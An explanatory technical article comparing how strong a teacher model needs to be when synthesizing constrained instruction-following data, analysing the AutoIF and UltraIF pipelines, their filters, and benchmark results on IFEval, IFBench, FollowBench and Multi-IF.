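# How strong the teacher model should be when synthesizing constrained instruction data

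## What does a teacher model do in making constrained instruction data?

Constrained instruction data is training material for language models in which each request comes with explicit requirements on the answer, such as a length limit, a format, a keyword or a tone. Developers use it to make models that do what a user asks down to the details. People can write such data by hand, but the work is slow, and complicated constraints trip up human writers often enough that their answers need rounds of checking. So developers give much of the work to another language model. That model is the teacher, and the model they train on the result is the student. (Some papers say "supervisor" or "supervision model" for the teacher.)

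A teacher model can do three separate jobs. Whether it should be the strongest model one can afford depends on which job it does and on how strength is measured, because the usual measures rank models differently.

### One instruction, three jobs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to recommend a Chinese book. To make the request harder for training, a developer requires the answer to be in Shakespearean style and no longer than 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu et al., 2024), the paper behind the AutoIF data pipeline, uses this pair of constraints as its example of a compound instruction. A few lines of code can count the tokens, but they can't tell whether a sentence sounds like Shakespeare.

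The constraint writer is the model that adds the two requirements to the plain request. Dong and colleagues begin with a small set of handwritten constraints, have a model write variations on them, and attach the results to real user queries. In *UltraIF*, An, Sheng and colleagues (2025) instead have a model split real prompts into a simple request and its constraints, then train another model to add constraints to new requests. They object that handwritten seeds lead to instructions that all look alike. A poor constraint writer can also produce requests that nobody could sensibly satisfy, such as a news article of two words.

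Next, the response generator writes the answer that the student will learn to imitate. Even large models often fail at this. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on prompts with up to five code-checkable constraints each. The best, Qwen-72B, met every constraint in 26% of cases. Llama-3.1-405B, more than five times as large, did so in 21%, and Llama3-8B in 6%. Training on such raw output would mostly teach the student to break constraints, so developers usually sample several responses to each prompt and discard the bad ones.

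Discarding responses that break a constraint requires a checker. For the 50-token limit, the checker can be a program, which gives the same result every time. For the Shakespearean style, An and colleagues ask a language model, "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?", and keep or reject the response based on its yes-or-no answer. AutoIF would discard the style constraint itself, because it drops any constraint that lacks working code to check it. The teacher still has a role when code does the checking, since in AutoIF the model that invents a constraint also writes the program that tests for it.

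One model can do all three jobs, or a developer can split them among several models and some code. When an experiment swaps a teacher that does all three jobs for another, the constraints, the responses and the checks change at once, so if the student improves, readers cannot tell which change helped.

### How the student learns from the data

Strong-to-weak distillation means training a student on data made by a more capable model, for instance training an 8-billion-parameter student on the responses of a 70-billion-parameter teacher. Self-alignment, in the strict sense that Dong and colleagues use, means training a model on data it made itself. An and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their teacher is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its maker has already trained to follow instructions, and their student is the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Base. The two have the same number of parameters, but the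 Instruct model starts out much better at following instructions. A good result from this arrangement therefore shows what a teacher of the student's own size can do, but not that a model can improve by training on its own data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of two training methods that recur throughout the literature, adjusts the student to give a higher probability to each response in the data, token by token. It does this for bad responses as well as good ones, so the student learns to copy any flaw the checker misses.

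Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs: for the same prompt, one response to favour (the "chosen" one) and one to avoid (the "rejected" one). Write π(y|x) for the probability that the student gives to response y on prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] ), where r(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

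Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. It can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor, which is why An and colleagues switch to a different loss in their last round.

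In offline DPO, the developer prepares the pairs before training. In online DPO, the student writes new responses during training and the checker sorts them into chosen and rejected. The teacher doesn't generate responses during this stage, so a stronger teacher can help only through the constraints and checks it supplies.

### Measuring whether a model keeps constraints

The standard test is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints, and covers 25 types of constraint that a program can check. Researchers can report the result in four ways and do not always say which they chose.

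Constraint following can be scored at the instruction level or the prompt level. The instruction-level score is the share of all constraints that the model meets, while the prompt-level score gives a response credit only if it meets every constraint in its prompt. An example in UK Government BEIS's *IFEval* documentation forbids commas, asks for at least three highlighted sections and sets a word count. A model that meets each of these constraints 90% of the time, independently, satisfies the whole prompt 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the time, or about 73%. Real failures may not be independent, so the prompt-level score could range from 70%, if no two failures ever occurred in the same response, to 90%, if they always occurred together. The prompt-level score is more useful for judging a response generator, because a response that meets only two of three constraints is still a bad example to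 imitate.

The other choice is between strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks the original and seven edited versions, made by removing asterisks used for bold or italics, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and gives credit if any version passes. This gives credit to an email that ends with the required postscript but sets it in bold. It also passes some real failures, such as an answer that meets the word limit only after the program deletes its first line. On the same set of responses, GPT-4 in 2023 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring.

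Three other benchmarks are common in this field. FollowBench adds constraints step by step over five levels of difficulty and covers matters such as style and situation, so it relies largely on a language model as judge. InfoBench breaks each instruction into small requirements and has a language model rate each one. Multi-IF uses code-checked constraints, as IFEval does, but spreads them over three turns of a conversation. Scores fall as the conversation goes on. In the results that An and colleagues list, GPT-4 drops from 81.5 in the first turn to 60.9 in the third. Checking with code keeps IFEval and Multi-IF scores from depending on a judge, as FollowBench and InfoBench scores partly do, but it can't measure qualities such as whether a text sounds like Shakespeare.

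AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard report a win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers one model's response to another's. Papers call both of them tests of "instruction following", but neither checks whether a response kept its constraints. Win rates and constraint scores can move in opposite directions, so either one alone can mislead. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on checkable constraints, its score on IFEval, which does check constraints, rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

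The two outcomes can also differ because of the data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of a larger training set. The selected subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did better on IFEval. Any claim that one teacher makes a "better" student therefore needs to specify the skill being compared.

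### Why IFEval stopped being enough

By the middle of 2025, IFEval was close to saturated. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They attribute this to overfitting, because developers had been generating training data aimed at this kind of test, in some cases by adding constraints from IFEval's own list of 25 types to synthetic instructions. A model trained on those types may be no better at following constraints that weren't in its training data.

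To find out, they wrote IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, all checkable by code, attached to 300 user prompts that had been kept out of public release. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Researchers now often use IFEval to test constraint types that occur in training and IFBench to test types that do not, as *DIAL* (2026) does. Using both is especially helpful for judging synthetic data, because training on constraints that happen to resemble IFEval's will raise the student's IFEval score even if the student has learned nothing more general.

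The scores in the table come from the Qwen3.5-397B model card, which Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published in early 2026, except those for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which come from Qwen's card for that model. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 87.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 87.1 |
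| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 89.5 |

The IFEval scores in the table span about four points. The cards do not specify which of the four IFEval scores they list, and that choice alone moved GPT-4's result by more than eight points in 2023, so the order in the first column means little. The same models still span more than 18 points on IFBench. Qwen's August 2026 card for Qwen3.8-27B includes IFBench but not IFEval.

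Models now score high on IFBench too. Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.5, and Alibaba Cloud reports 79.1 for Qwen3.7-Max and 77.0 for its competitor DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benchmark's 58 constraint types have been public since 2025, so a high score now is weaker evidence about unseen constraints than it was when the benchmark came out.

### What counts as a strong teacher

Papers usually define teacher strength by parameter count, scores on general benchmarks, or how well the teacher itself follows constraints. These don't always go together.

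Models that know more often do not follow constraints better. Qwen3.5-397B, the larger of the two Qwen models in the table, scores higher than the 27B model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but lower on IFEval, and the two tie on IFBench. Their sizes are also hard to compare, because the 397B model activates just 17 billion parameters per token, while the 27B model uses all of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 comes second in the table on knowledge and last on both tests of constraints. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern in Qwen's August card, with the best score there on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (91.3), and the worst on IFBench (62.5).

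Measures of constraint adherence also disagree with each other. In the baselines that Dong and colleagues reported in 2024, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on IFEval, 77.8 to 76.9 at prompt level under strict scoring, but GPT-4 scored much higher on FollowBench, 77.9 to 60.9. Some of that gap may come from the judging, since GPT-4 is a common judge for FollowBench and could favour its own style of answer, but this seems unlikely to account for all 17 points. These results could support choosing either model as the teacher.

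The right measure of a teacher model depends on its job. IFBench is useful for judging a response generator, whose output has to satisfy constraints. It is much less useful for judging a checker that must recognise Shakespearean style in a response, and almost useless for predicting whether a constraint writer will write varied and sensible requirements.

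## Does a stronger teacher help when one model does every job?

In June 2024, Dong and colleagues trained the same student separately on data from two teachers: Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The student taught by GPT-4 scored far higher on IFEval but no better on FollowBench. Each teacher did all three jobs in AutoIF, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which jobs gave GPT-4 its advantage, but other results from the same pipeline narrow the possibilities.

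### How AutoIF makes its data

AutoIF starts from 36 handwritten constraints, such as a ban on words containing the letter E. The teacher produces 100 rewrites of each, and the pipeline removes duplicates. The prompt specifies constraints that are "about the format but not style" and easy for a Python function to evaluate, and it lists writing like a Shakespearean character as an example of what to avoid.

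One constraint in the paper's samples is to keep the answer under 50 characters. The teacher writes several verification functions for it, which are short programs that return True if a response meets the constraint. With each function, the teacher writes three test cases, which are sample responses labelled True or False. AutoIF runs every function on every test case. It drops any function that doesn't run or that gives the expected result on half the test cases or fewer. It also drops any test case on which half the functions or fewer give the expected result. If no functions or no test cases remain, AutoIF drops the constraint too.

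In the next step, back-translation, the teacher turns each function back into a plain-language constraint. A small, separate natural language inference model compares this constraint with the original and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. AutoIF discards only the contradictions, about 15% of the total.

The pipeline joins each surviving constraint to 16 real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The teacher writes eight responses to each combined prompt, and AutoIF keeps those that pass more than half of the verification functions. The teacher then rates each remaining response from 1 to 10 on how well it answers the request, and AutoIF drops those below 8. This rating is meant to catch absurd combinations, such as the two-word news article, that the verification functions alone would pass.

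The remaining responses are the SFT data. For offline DPO, chosen responses pass more than half of the functions and rejected responses fail all of them. Online DPO uses the same functions to sort the student's responses.

### Errors that the checks let through

The 0.5 thresholds amount to a majority vote among programs written by the same teacher model. A vote removes occasional mistakes, but not one that the teacher makes most of the time. For example, the function that Dong and colleagues print for the 50-character constraint accepts answers of exactly 50 characters, which "under 50" should exclude. Suppose four out of five functions have this fault, and one test case correctly labels a 50-character answer as False. Only one function agrees with that label, so AutoIF discards the correct test case and keeps the faulty functions.

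Another printed function is worse. It is meant to check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares the last character of each line, not the sound, and requires the pattern AAABB. The verse printed beside it does not rhyme AABBA, but it passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. A student that trains on this example learns that the verse is a correct answer.

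Later work suggests that such faults are common in checks written by models. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mainly from model output miss many of the bugs in human-written code, and can make model-written programs look better than they are. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model draft sets of Python checks for maths, code, function calls and instruction following, then searched for revisions that did better on labelled examples. The revised sets scored up to 55 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100. Some of the checks tested whether an answer was correct, which is harder than counting characters, but first drafts with that much room for improvement are still a poor basis for filtering data.

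AutoIF's filters help. Dong and colleagues removed them one at a time, with Qwen2-72B as teacher and Qwen2-7B as student, and measured the student after online DPO. The IFEval column gives loose prompt-level accuracy.

| Filters | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| All in place | 46.6 | 56.6 |
| No back-translation | 45.8 | 55.9 |
| No relevance score | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| No cross-check of functions and test cases | 45.0 | 55.1 |
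| None of the three | 44.4 | 54.0 |

The untrained student scores 43.6 on IFEval, so the whole procedure adds 3.0 points, and removing the filters loses 2.2 of them. Stricter thresholds could help further. When Dong and colleagues raised the pass rate required of a constraint's functions, the dataset shrank but the student improved. For responses, a threshold of 80% worked best, and requiring a perfect pass rate did worse, presumably because it left too little data.

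Checking code mainly helps the student follow constraints, while scoring relevance mainly helps it answer correctly. *Toward Verifiable Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps in a later pipeline for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. The teacher was GPT-4-turbo and the student was Mistral-7B. Removing the code check lowered the student's constraint score on the paper's own benchmark by 8.1 points, but its score for correct answers by only 0.4. Removing the relevance score lowered the constraint score by 4.0 points and the score for correct answers by 10.3. A teacher that codes well but judges relevance badly could therefore produce a student that follows constraints but answers poorly.

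### Replacing Qwen2-72B with GPT-4

The table gives the main comparison, with Qwen2-7B as the student throughout. IFEval is again loose prompt-level accuracy.

| Stage of training | IFEval, taught by Qwen2-72B | IFEval, taught by GPT-4 | FollowBench, taught by Qwen2-72B | FollowBench, taught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
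| SFT and offline DPO | 44.7 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT and online DPO | 46.6 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 55.7 |

After online DPO, the student taught by GPT-4 leads by 12.9 points on IFEval and trails by 0.9 on FollowBench. The IFEval gap is too large to be chance, because sampling error with 541 prompts would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. The FollowBench gap is small enough to ignore. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper reports the same numbers.

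GPT-4's advantage on IFEval also holds for other students. For the published version, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.8 to 33 billion parameters on each teacher's SFT data. Data from Qwen2-72B raised the students' loose instruction-level scores by about 6 points, and data from GPT-4 raised them by more than 12. GPT-4's data gave higher scores at every size. Dong and colleagues did not report FollowBench scores for these students.

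Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to the variety of work in AutoIF. The teacher has to rewrite text, write code and judge quality, so a model with stronger general abilities should do better overall. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which job accounts for the lead. The results from each training stage narrow it down a little. After SFT, the gap on IFEval is 8.4 points. Online DPO starts from the SFT model and adds 6.6 points for the student taught by GPT-4, against 2.1 for the other student. Since the teacher writes no responses in this stage, the extra 4.5 points must come from GPT-4's constraints, its functions, the number of prompts or the student's better starting point.

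In their 2024 preprint, Dong and colleagues explain that they used earlier in-house Qwen models for the comparison because Alibaba had already used AutoIF to train the released Qwen2-Instruct models. This avoids testing AutoIF on models already trained with it, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

### Why IFEval rises and FollowBench doesn't

The most likely reason is that AutoIF keeps only constraints that code can check. All of IFEval's constraints are of this kind, but *SPaR* (2024), a paper on a rival training method, describes FollowBench's as more subjective. GPT-4 may well understand such subjective constraints better than Qwen2-72B, but AutoIF gives it almost no opportunity to teach them.

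The teachers' own scores fit this account. On IFEval, GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B were about equal, at 79.3 and 80.4, but on FollowBench GPT-4 scored 77.9 and Qwen2-72B only 62.9. Their students showed the opposite pattern, with a large gap on IFEval and none on FollowBench. So a teacher's own constraint adherence did not predict its student's in this experiment. Sampling and filtering help explain this, because one good response in eight is enough if a sound function rejects the other seven.

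Training on code-checkable constraints also improved FollowBench scores somewhat, by 4.3 points for the student taught by Qwen2-72B and 3.4 for the one taught by GPT-4. The stronger teacher therefore didn't improve this transfer, and more training on its data may even have made the student's gains less general. With GPT-4's data, offline DPO raised IFEval by 6.4 points over SFT but lowered FollowBench by 0.7, though a drop that small could be noise. Judge bias probably doesn't explain why the stronger teacher failed to help on FollowBench, since a GPT-4 judge that favoured its own style would have raised the score of the student GPT-4 taught.

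GPT-4's constraints might also have been closer to IFEval's than Qwen2-72B's were. Dong and colleagues checked how much the training data overlapped in wording with the test prompts and found 3.6% for GPT-4 and 3.5% for Qwen2-72B, both below the 4.8% for plain ShareGPT data. Copied prompts are therefore an unlikely cause, but shared types of constraint are still possible, since two prompts can both set a word limit without sharing a phrase. Testing on IFBench could have separated the two explanations, but it did not exist yet.

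### More data or better data?

GPT-4 also produced more data. Its student trained on 25,000 SFT examples and 15,000 DPO pairs, while Qwen2-72B's student trained on 10,000 and 4,000. Part of the difference existed before any filtering, when GPT-4 had 210,000 items and Qwen2-72B had 123,000. Dong and colleagues do not explain why. The rest arose because a larger share of GPT-4's items survived filtering, about 12% compared with 8%. A higher survival rate is a benefit of a stronger teacher, but a developer could get a larger starting set from the weaker teacher by running it for longer.

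A result from Dong and colleagues weakens this objection less than it seems to. With 1/64 of GPT-4's DPO pairs, or about 230, the student reached nearly 55% on IFEval. They describe this as a rise of 11.4 points and as strong evidence of the data's quality, but the rise is measured from the untrained student. AutoIF applies DPO only after SFT, and the student already scored 52.9 after SFT on all 25,000 of GPT-4's examples. If the small run began from that model, as seems almost certain, SFT had already added about nine of the points and the 230 pairs added about two.

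Their runs with smaller SFT sets are more useful. The student improved steadily as the set grew from 1/64 of GPT-4's examples to all of them. If the smallest run scored 44, where the chart's vertical axis starts, and each doubling added the same amount, then six doublings added 8.9 points, or about 1.5 each. Going from 25,000 examples down to 10,000 reverses 1.3 doublings, which would lower the score by about two points. The same arithmetic for the DPO pairs, from 55 to 59.3 over six doublings, suggests that going from 15,000 pairs to 4,000 would lower the score by roughly a point and a half.

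By this rough estimate, quantity explains three or four points of the 14.6-point gap after offline DPO. The estimate could be too low, because a random tenth of a dataset still contains many of its distinct constraints, so these runs don't show what would happen if GPT-4 had written fewer kinds of constraint. Still, the number of examples is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4's lead. Training the student on equal amounts of data from each teacher would have answered the question.

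### Is it the teacher's coding ability?

Dong and colleagues suggest that coding ability matters most, because the teacher's functions determine which data survives. They compare three teachers on MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and find that the teachers rank in the same order on coding, on the share of samples that pass the relevance score, and on the student's IFEval score. The last three columns below come from matching the IFEval scores in this comparison to the paper's main results, and are not part of the comparison itself.

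| Teacher | MBPP | Pass rate | Student's IFEval | Student and training | IFEval before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 70.4 | 26% | 43.1 | LLaMA3-8B, online DPO | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73.9 | 28% | 44.7 | Qwen2-7B, offline DPO | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 87.5 | 34% | 59.3 | Qwen2-7B, offline DPO | 43.6 | 15.7 |

Three results are weak evidence, and these three aren't comparable. The student in the LLaMA row appears to be a different model, trained in a different way, and it started 17.5 points lower than Qwen2-7B. Its gain was the largest of the three, although its teacher was the weakest coder. With offline DPO, as in the other rows, LLaMA3-8B scored 41.6, a gain of 15.5 points that nearly equals the gain from GPT-4's data. Comparing gains isn't fair either, because a student that starts lower has more room to improve. Still, the original comparison shows a neat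 ordering only because it treats two students as one.

Each teacher scores the relevance of its own responses, so a lenient teacher would have a high pass rate even if its data were mediocre. The pass rate also doesn't predict how much data remains after the whole pipeline. LLaMA3-70B had the lowest pass rate but kept the largest share of its unfiltered data of the three teachers, about 18%, or 15,000 SFT examples.

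The remaining comparison is between Qwen2-72B and GPT-4 as teachers of the same student. GPT-4 scored 13.6 points higher on coding, but the two models also differed in many other ways. The experiments that removed filters give some indirect support to the coding explanation. With Qwen2-72B as teacher, removing every filter lowered the student's IFEval score by 2.2 points. In the retrieval pipeline, where GPT-4-turbo wrote the functions, removing the code check alone lowered the IFEval score by 7.8 points. Perhaps functions from a better programmer are more useful, but the students, data and training all differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would keep Qwen2-72B's constraints and responses and have GPT-4 rewrite only the functions.

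### Teachers no stronger than the student

AutoIF also improves models that act as their own teachers. Qwen2-72B, trained by online DPO on data it generated itself, rose from 62.9 to 67.5 on FollowBench and from 80.4 to 82.3 on IFEval. LLaMA3-70B rose from 60.9 to 66.5 and from 83.8 to 85.6 on the same benchmarks, respectively. The preprint lists the LLaMA3-70B results under online DPO, but the published version lists the same numbers under SFT.

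Dong and colleagues conclude from these gains of 4.6 and 5.6 points that larger models benefit more from AutoIF. The evidence is weak, since Qwen2-7B gained 4.3 points with Qwen2-72B as its teacher, almost as much as the 72B model gained from teaching itself. FollowBench scores also vary widely between papers. In *SPaR*, the untrained LLaMA3-70B-Instruct scores 70.8, about ten points above the baseline in the AutoIF paper and higher than AutoIF's trained version. The same model's IFEval scores are nearly identical in the two papers, at 83.7 and 83.8, so the discrepancy probably comes from differences in running or judging FollowBench. Gains measured within one paper can still be real, but comparing FollowBench scores across papers is unreliable.

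The published version adds two experiments with small teachers, and their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger teacher always helps. In one, a 3-billion-parameter model taught Qwen2-7B. (The paper calls this teacher Qwen2-3B-Instruct, although its list of Qwen2 sizes does not include 3B.) The student scored 46.0 on IFEval and 53.0 on FollowBench. With SFT data from Qwen2-72B, a teacher 24 times as large, the same student scored 44.5 and 53.3.

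In the other, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct taught LLaMA3-8B, its own untuned base model. The table compares the result with that of SFT on data from LLaMA3-70B.

| Teacher of LLaMA3-8B | IFEval prompts, strict | IFEval prompts, loose | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 26.1 | 11.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 37.7 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 28.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 |

The 8B teacher's student scores higher than the 70B teacher's under strict scoring but lower under loose scoring, which allows the scoring program to strip opening and closing lines or asterisks. The 70B teacher's student gains 11.6 points under loose scoring. It may have copied a habit of introducing its answers, since LLaMA3-70B itself gains 6.0 points under loose scoring.

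Dong and colleagues do not specify which kind of training they used with the small teachers. If it was online DPO, Qwen2-72B leads the 3B teacher slightly on IFEval (46.6 to 46.0) and by more on FollowBench (56.6 to 53.0). If it was SFT, the 72B teacher has no meaningful advantage. In either case, going from 3 to 72 billion parameters helped IFEval scores far less than going from Qwen2-72B to GPT-4. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a teacher will do in AutoIF.

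### Knowledge, maths and code

Training on constraints with Qwen2-72B as teacher did not make the student worse at other tasks. The table covers exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval) and English (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and Python programming (HumanEval).

| Training of Qwen2-7B | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 64.4 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT conversations only | 70.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 52.4 |
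| AutoIF, online DPO | 76.0 | 64.8 | 72.3 | 58.2 |

Dong and colleagues credit the stable scores largely to the ShareGPT data that AutoIF builds on. But in their own baseline, training on ShareGPT conversations alone lowered all four scores, GSM8K by nearly 12 points. AutoIF takes its user requests from ShareGPT but has the teacher write new responses. Those responses, or the filters applied to them, are a more likely reason the student kept its abilities.

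The much weaker LLaMA3-8B, taught by LLaMA3-70B, rose from 4.5 to 32.5 on GSM8K and from 0.6 to 38.4 on HumanEval. AutoIF accounts for only part of these gains, since training on ShareGPT alone raised the scores to 20.5 and 38.1, it seems mostly by teaching an untuned model to answer questions at all. The two 70B-class models that taught themselves held steady or improved slightly on all four tests.

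Qwen2-7B also improved at open-ended requests after online DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 11.9% to 18.6%, and its InfoBench score rose from 79.3 to 82.8. Dong and colleagues do not name the teacher for these two results. They also report no scores for knowledge, maths or code for the student that GPT-4 taught, so their experiments do not show whether the stronger teacher improved the student at anything beyond following constraints that code can check.

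## Can a model of the student's own size teach better than a larger one?

AutoIF tested small teachers only briefly, alongside its main experiments, but the question is nearly central to UltraIF, a pipeline from early 2025. An and colleagues trained the same untuned student, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, on about 10,000 items supervised by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and separately on the same number supervised by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the smaller supervisor gives better performance, and note that this agrees with work by Hui and colleagues on small models as constraint writers. UltraIF's scores support this conclusion on some benchmarks and contradict it on others.

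### How UltraIF makes its data

UltraIF extracts its constraints from real requests. The 70B model identifies constraints on content, numbers, style, format and language in a ShareGPT request, such as one for ten Chinese books in Shakespeare's tone. For each constraint, the model rewrites the request without that constraint and writes a yes/no question that tests for it. Removing the Shakespearean tone, for example, leaves a request for ten Chinese books. This step drops requests with no constraints and produces about 200,000 pairs.

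An and colleagues then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do the reverse. Their model, UltraComposer, takes a simplified request and produces the fuller one along with its evaluation question. Given a new request, it adds a constraint of the kind ShareGPT users tend to add. For example, it turns "What is the meaning of life?" into a request for an explanation in five paragraphs, and a request to explain Merkle trees (a data structure used in blockchains) into one to explain them to a ten-year-old. Running UltraComposer on its own output adds further constraints.

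Next, the teacher writes several responses to each new request and answers the evaluation questions about them. Responses that pass become SFT data, and each DPO pair combines a passing response with a failing one. UltraIF doesn't use code to check responses, so it can keep constraints that code can't verify, such as "in the style of a gothic horror author".

The same composer writes the constraints for both teachers, so replacing the 70B model with the 8B model changes only the model that writes and checks the responses. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Qwen2-72B and GPT-4 in AutoIF, where the model that writes the constraints changes too.

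### The 70B teacher against the 8B teacher

The table gives the two students' scores. The LiveBench scores cover only the instruction-following part of that benchmark. The DPO stage used about 8,000 items over three rounds, with more constraints in each round.

| Benchmark | SFT, 8B teacher | SFT, 70B teacher | DPO, 8B teacher | DPO, 70B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval prompts, strict | 55.82 | 53.97 | 56.93 | 58.22 |
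| IFEval prompts, loose | 58.78 | 58.59 | 64.14 | 65.25 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 55.59 | 52.55 | 58.63 | 58.14 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 36.72 | 29.34 | 42.04 | 35.65 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 28.07 | 22.29 | 31.20 | 26.55 |
| LiveBench | 46.60 | 42.20 | 54.20 | 49.50 |
| InfoBench | 77.78 | 81.91 | 79.86 | 83.56 |
| FollowBench | 55.88 | 59.50 | 58.56 | 59.99 |

The IFEval result is close to a tie. A lead of 1.85 points under strict scoring is ten prompts out of 541, and under loose scoring the lead is only one prompt. After DPO, the 70B teacher's student leads by seven prompts under strict scoring. Changing the loss function for the final round of DPO made a larger difference of eight prompts, raising that student's score from 56.75 with ordinary DPO throughout to 58.22. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found flawed or ambiguous prompts among the 541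 and corrected them before using the benchmark.

Larger gaps than these can still be inconclusive. In *UP-MOPD* (2026), two models' loose IFEval scores differed by 3.14 points, or 17 prompts. The interval around the difference ran from 0.37 to 5.91, which just excludes zero, but an exact test on the same prompts gave a p-value of 0.15. That test compares the models prompt by prompt, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends because it removes some of the noise with no downside. An and colleagues report only overall scores, so readers can't run this test on the paper's student models.

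The 8B teacher's best result is on the later turns of Multi-IF, where its student leads by 7.4 and 5.8 points after SFT and by 6.4 and 4.7 after DPO. Multi-IF has 4,501 conversations, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points. It is less clear whether a second training run would give the same lead, because UltraIF reports no repeat runs. The DPO scores are not an independent repeat, since each DPO student starts from the SFT student in the same comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as sampling error would suggest, though its setting was quite different and the figure may not apply here.

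The 70B teacher does better on InfoBench and FollowBench, the two benchmarks in the table that GPT-4 judges. The others are scored with code or against objective answers. (The main text of the UltraIF paper groups LiveBench with the model-judged tests, but its appendix describes objective scoring.) The 70B teacher's lead on the two judged benchmarks probably reflects better answers in general rather than better teaching of subjective constraints, because UltraIF's added constraints seem to have contributed almost nothing there. In the same paper, a student trained on 10,000 plain ShareGPT items scored 81.56 on InfoBench and 59.59 on FollowBench, about the same as the student that the 70B model taught through UltraIF, although the ShareGPT student's strict IFEval score was ten points lower.

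DPO could in principle show which teacher checks responses better. An and colleagues call this stage online, so the student presumably wrote the responses itself. Under strict scoring on IFEval, the 70B teacher's student gained 4.3 points and the other teacher's student gained 1.1. Under loose scoring, the gains were 6.7 and 5.4. Most of the 70B teacher's apparent advantage therefore concerns introductions, closing remarks and asterisks, which loose scoring forgives, so it is weak evidence of better checking.

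The choice of pipeline also seems to matter more under strict scoring than under loose scoring. With the 70B model as teacher and SFT on 10,000 items, UltraIF beat a reimplementation of AutoIF by 6.8 points on strict IFEval but by only 1.7 on loose. UltraIF's prompt for the response generator forbids openings such as "Here is the answer", which may explain much of the difference.

### Learning from a sibling and learning from oneself

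An and colleagues label the runs with the 8B teacher "self-alignment", but a 70B model split the ShareGPT requests and wrote the evaluation questions from which the composer learned. In the abstract of the published paper, from November 2025, they more carefully describe "using only 8B model as response generator and evaluator", which leaves out the constraint writer. Their experiment can't show whether an 8B model could have done the decomposition as well.

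The 8B teacher and the student are also related but different models, and Meta's post-training, which reportedly used tens of millions of instruction examples, put the teacher far ahead. The teacher scores 69.13 on strict IFEval, while the student scores only 55.82 after training on its 10,000 items. Training on the teacher's responses gives the student some of the benefit of Meta's data.

An and colleagues also tested the stricter case of a model that learns from itself and so has no such source to draw on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote responses, checked them, and then trained on the ones it kept. Across several training set sizes, it improved by 2.4 to 5.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 to 5.4 on Multi-IF. It also gained 2.5 points on LiveBench and 2.3 on FollowBench. The smaller IFEval gains could be due to chance, but the Multi-IF gains are less likely to be. The model produced only the responses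 and the checks, since the constraints still came from the composer.

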